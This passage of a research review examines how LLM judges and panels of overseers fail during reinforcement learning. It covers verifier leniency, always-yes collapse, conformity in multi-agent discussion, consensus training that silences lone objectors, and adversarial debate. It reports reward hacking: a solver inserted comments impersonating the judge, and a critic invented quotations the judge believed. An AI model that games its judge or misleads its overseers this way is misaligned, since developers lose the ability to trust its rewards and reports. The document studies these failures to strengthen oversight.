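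The judge did not see the correct answers to the training problems, but its calibration used labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor mention "about a hundred labels" in their abstract, but for the training runs they fitted two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written. The fit mainly lowered the judge's scores, turning a probability of 50% into 36%, so its uncalibrated scores had been too high.

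Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the correct answers (76.9%). Training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Throughout the 100 training steps, the judge's average probability stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge.

On the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the reward was too generous on average, but the judge still rejected most wrong answers. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, while only 17% were. With a cutoff of 50%, it accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training and only 65% of correct ones.

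Calibration alone probably did not prevent exploitation. Wang also calibrated each judge on labelled answers from before training, and those judges still failed. A two-parameter fit with a positive slope preserves the order of scores, so a wrong answer that outscored a correct one still does after calibration. The larger judge's better ranking may have mattered more, since its AUROC was 0.956 on the model's own answers during training. A standard readout of the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model, calibrated on the same labels, also stayed below true accuracy. But the two studies differ in problems, training settings and length, and Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each version only once.

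### Why accepted errors leave no trace in the training record

A rising pass rate can hide a fall in correct answers. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 90% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%, correct accepted answers fall from 42% to 36% of all answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a monitor using only the training record cannot tell whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. In their setting, the verifier is frozen and accepts every correct answer. The record contains every answer and verdict, but it would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong. A judge that first solves the problem itself avoids this limit because its solution adds information that is not in the record.

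They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Checking some of the accepted answers against the truth during training largely fixed this. With checks on a random quarter of them, the final model was correct 95.2% of the time. The checks worked well partly because they were always right and the task was simple. If accepted errors were rare or varied, random checks would miss more of them.

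### When the judge's own weights change

Training a judge on verdicts that another model prefers can directly make it more generous. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model answers, judges its answers, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that picks the better of two judgements, and training updates all three roles. The meta-judge came to prefer the judgement that gave the higher score almost every time, and after two rounds the average score the judge gave had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5.

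In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) describe "always-yes collapse", in which a model that both answers and judges raises its reward by approving almost everything. They trained Command R7B this way on instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. With a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score was 73.8% after 200 steps. The comparison suggests that updating the judge caused the drop, although the runs differed in length. Dash and colleagues infer the leniency from the falling score and do not report a false acceptance rate.

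They stabilised training with labelled examples and a penalty on "yes" verdicts for responses that had failed at least one requirement. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The labels give training an external reference, but the penalty relies on the model's own judgement of which responses failed.

A judge that is itself trained can also become too strict. Pan and colleagues compared CoVerRL with a baseline they adapted from another group's method. The baseline's verifier was trained on majority-vote labels that weren't balanced between accepted and rejected solutions, and it ended up rejecting almost every solution, including correct ones.

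Freezing the judge prevents both kinds of drift, but the judge may then fall behind the model it oversees. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the answering model improved, while training the two models together lowered the verifier's error rate. That rate combines false acceptances and false rejections, so it does not show whether the frozen verifier became more lenient.

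## Experiments with debaters and panels of judges

If one judge accepts plausible mistakes, other models might point them out. Researchers use "debate" for at least three ways of doing this. Suppose an agent proposes deleting a branch, and only one of three overseers notices that colleagues still use it. In a discussion, the overseers read each other's reasons and revise their verdicts over several rounds. In consensus training, developers also update the model towards the verdict that most of the group reached. In adversarial debate, one model defends the deletion, a critic attacks it, and each earns a reward for persuading a judge.

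Discussion and consensus training aim for agreement, so an overseer who noticed a problem can meet that goal by dropping the objection, whereas a critic who concedes in adversarial debate loses reward. Most of the experiments use questions with known answers, often in mathematics or science, so any conclusion about overseers that accept or reject actions is an inference.

### Discussions that end in a shared mistake

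Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B discuss exam questions with ten options each. The models first answered alone, then revised their answers three times after reading summaries of what all of them had said. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. On 469 of those (23.9%), all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

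Discussion also settled many disputes correctly. Only 138 of the 4,158 questions ended without unanimous agreement, so at least 1,356 of the disputed ones (69%) must have ended in agreement on the right answer. But agreement after a dispute was less reliable than agreement from the start. Of the 2,195 questions on which the models never disagreed, they were unanimously wrong on 117 (5.3%). Disputed questions are probably harder, which would explain some of the difference. A developer who sees only the final answers cannot tell which agreements began as disputes.

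Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a way to decide when not to act on an agreement:

1. Each model gives a probability for every option, and the method averages them.
2. Using questions with known answers, the method finds a threshold that the right option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time.
3. On a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

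This sent 81.9% of the 586 unanimous mistakes to a person, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements. A reviewer would see about 1,575 questions and catch 480 mistakes, and the error rate among the remaining agreements would fall from 14.6% to about 4%. A simpler rule, acting only when the leading option had an average probability of at least 95%, did nearly as well. It caught 79.4% of the mistakes and sent 26.8% of the correct agreements for review.

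Unlike a vote, the method can take one model's doubt into account. In law, the final threshold was only 0.3%, so a single model that gave another option a 1% chance could trigger a review. But 95.9% of the correct agreements in law also went to review. In mathematics, the threshold was 26%, so a single model would have needed to be at least 78% confident in another option to trigger a review.

The 95% guarantee is less useful for an overseer that rarely sees harmful actions. If only 2% of actions are harmful, an overseer that accepts everything satisfies the guarantee without sending anything to a person. A developer would need to calibrate the threshold separately on harmful actions, which requires labelled examples.

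### Agents that give up correct answers

A group can go wrong even if one of its members starts with the right answer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked at common-sense questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. After five rounds of discussion, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had failed to agree on the right answer in 86.4% of these cases. This figure includes disagreements they never resolved, so it overstates how often the correct agent gave up its answer. With a third copy, the failure rate fell to 49.4%. Across all questions, the pair's accuracy was 83.7%, slightly below a single copy's 85.0%.

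Agents that echoed their peers more also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, score the echoing. They told it to treat switching to a peer's answer without independent reasoning as a sign of echoing, so part of the correlation comes from how echoing was measured.

They also used prompts to make agents more agreeable or more argumentative. The worst teams usually consisted of very agreeable agents, while many of the best combined both kinds. But the effect was small. Two Qwen3 32B agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions across all combinations of prompts. Telling an overseer to stand its ground may therefore not be enough.

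Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested groups of ten identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time and lost up to 70.0% of their correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. The final vote could discard a correct answer that some agent had given, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. These maximums come from different models and tasks.

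Model copies that revised their own answers without seeing each other's did at least as well as copies that discussed them, and discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two peers. Larger models and groups whose members have assigned roles may behave differently.

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three agents discuss open-ended medical questions. Among agents who gave the same answer, discussion reduced contradictions between matched reasoning steps from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the steps also became less similar in meaning. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the comparison leaves out the 14% of questions on which no two agents agreed after discussion. When Wang and Yang required agents to cite a medical fact for each claim and say whether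 they agreed with specific claims by others, the reasoning became more similar. More similar reasoning is not necessarily more correct, but the format lets readers see when an agent changes its answer without a reason.

As with majority-vote training, the direction of this pressure would depend on the initial majority. If most overseers accept at first, those who yield to it will mostly withdraw objections.

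### Training on the group's conclusion

Consensus training turns this pressure into a reward. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model, without an answer key, to prefer responses that gave the group's most common answer over those that did not. The table shows results for one version of the method, tested with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems.

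| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All three copies agree | 13.4% | 43.4% |
| No two copies agree | 45.6% | 19.8% |
| Unreadable answers | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 49.6% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy of one copy answering alone | 23.0% | 43.9% |

Full agreement rose by 30 points and the group's accuracy by nine. This gap doesn't show that most of the new agreement came without gains in accuracy, because a group's majority answer can be right before all three copies agree on it. The accuracy of a single copy rose by 21 points. Some of the change also came from copies learning to finish within the 256-token limit.

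The results are clearer in a test without that limit. The share of samples that matched the majority rose by 25.0 points and accuracy rose by 24.7, so nearly all of the added agreement seems to have been on correct answers. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a different set of problems, agreement rose by 19.0 points and accuracy by 15.8, so slightly more of the added agreement may have been on wrong answers.

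Majority answers were useful labels here because they were correct much more often than minority answers. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses. Samanta and colleagues found that training worked mainly by making minority responses less likely. If the training data had the same mix, more than a quarter of the responses the models learned to avoid were correct.

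If the same method trained overseers, it would teach them to avoid the response of the one that noticed the shared branch. A group that always accepts would agree perfectly, as in the uninformative equilibria of peer prediction. The method could not correct such a group because there would be no minority to train on.

### Consensus among different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer could use the consensus of other models instead. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this without having the models discuss their answers. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems, and Liu fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached a target answer, using at most two per problem. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the correct answer. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500,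 in percentage points.

| Model trained | Own majority | Consensus of other models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |

For the smaller model, training on outside consensus gave most of the benefit of training on correct answers and three times the benefit of training on self-agreement. For the larger model, self-agreement worked as well as outside consensus. Liu explains that a stronger model's own answers are already reliable enough to train on. The smaller model may also have gained from better teachers, and not only from more varied errors, because all three of the other models were larger than this 1.5-billion-parameter model and two of them specialised in mathematics. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

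Liu measured how strongly errors overlap. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. If three models each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, Liu's formula for the chance that all three give the same wrong answer is

s³ × e × (ek + 1)/(k + 1) × (ek + 2)/(k + 2), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

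Here s is the probability that a model that errs picks the most common wrong answer. On an open-ended mathematics problem, s may be small because wrong answers vary. If s is one half, three models that all err will agree on that answer only an eighth of the time. When the only possible verdicts are "accept" and "reject", there is only one wrong verdict, so s is 1 and models that all err always agree.

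For example, suppose three overseers each accept 20% of harmful actions. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same harmful action 0.8% of the time. That rises to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.47, as for different model families, and to 12.6% with a correlation of 0.68, as for three runs of one model. Using different families would therefore remove about a third of the unanimous misses, but would still leave about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. These figures assume that errors in accepting actions overlap as much as errors in answering questions.

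How often the models make the same mistake depends on the subject. When Liu's panel of four models was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. On one chemistry question, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. A shared convention like this could also lead several overseers to treat the same harmful action as routine.

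### A critic with a reason to object

Adversarial debate rewards objections instead of agreement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both solver and critic. It worked as follows:

1. The solver answers a difficult mathematics problem.
2. The critic sees the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. It does this eight times.
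4. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest.

The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used correct answers.

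The debate runs also learned more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and only half of each batch trained the solver. This may partly explain why the judge took longer to fail, but it would not explain the higher peak accuracy. The gain in peak accuracy is modest. For a developer without labels, the more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

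The critic creates the opposite risk, that the judge will reject correct solutions. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, so the judge must have been rejecting nearly all solutions, including correct ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because it got no reward for conceding. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, although the solver's accuracy rose.

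Correct objections did not automatically persuade the judge either. A critic trained with correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. When the judge could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable.

### When a critic helps the judge

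*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to accept-or-reject oversight because it measures false acceptances directly. A judge decides whether a stronger model's program or puzzle solution is correct. In one condition, the judge reads only that model's defence of its answer. In the other, it also hears from a critic, which can agree or disagree. No model is trained during the experiment.

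In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left false rejections about the same. These included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In the other two pairings, debate had no measurable effect.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The critics in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, the judge verified the answer in 67% to 82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, tending instead to summarise the critic's view. Both requirements were unmet in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

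Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed little. The extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement, since on programming problems, replacing the critic with a second defender did not help in the same way. Reading an unchallenged defence made judges more likely to accept answers in general. An overseer that reads only an agent's own justification may therefore be more lenient than one that reads no argument.

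### What happens to a lone objector

These arrangements treat a lone objection differently. In a discussion, the objector can persuade the others, but if it gives way, the final record shows unanimous acceptance. Consensus training teaches the objector not to object next time. Independent verdicts keep the objection on record, even if a vote overrules it. Adversarial debate gives the critic a reason to keep objecting, even when nothing is wrong.

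Whether to protect every objection depends on how often objectors are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 20 are harmful, and an overseer catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With three such overseers and independent errors, the expected numbers are:

| Overseers that flag the action | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 840 | 0.02% |
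| One | 1.9 | 133 | 1.4% |
| Two | 7.7 | 7 | 52% |
| Three | 10.2 | 0.1 | 99% |

In this case, a lone objector is nearly always wrong. A person who reviewed every lone objection would check about 135 of them to find two harmful actions. But Glass and Miron found that when a judge flagged a response in only one of five passes, a human agreed with the flag slightly more than half the time. A developer therefore needs to label some of the overruled objections to know how often they are right.

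Overruling an objection in one case also does less damage than training against it. Suppose consensus training made each overseer flag half as often, catching 40% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 2.5% of the rest. A majority vote of three overseers would then catch 35% of harmful actions instead of 90%, yet the overseers would be unanimous on 91% of all actions instead of 85%.

A developer can use discussion and still keep this information by recording each overseer's verdict before it sees the others'. If an overseer later withdraws an objection, a critic or a person could check whether the discussion had answered it.
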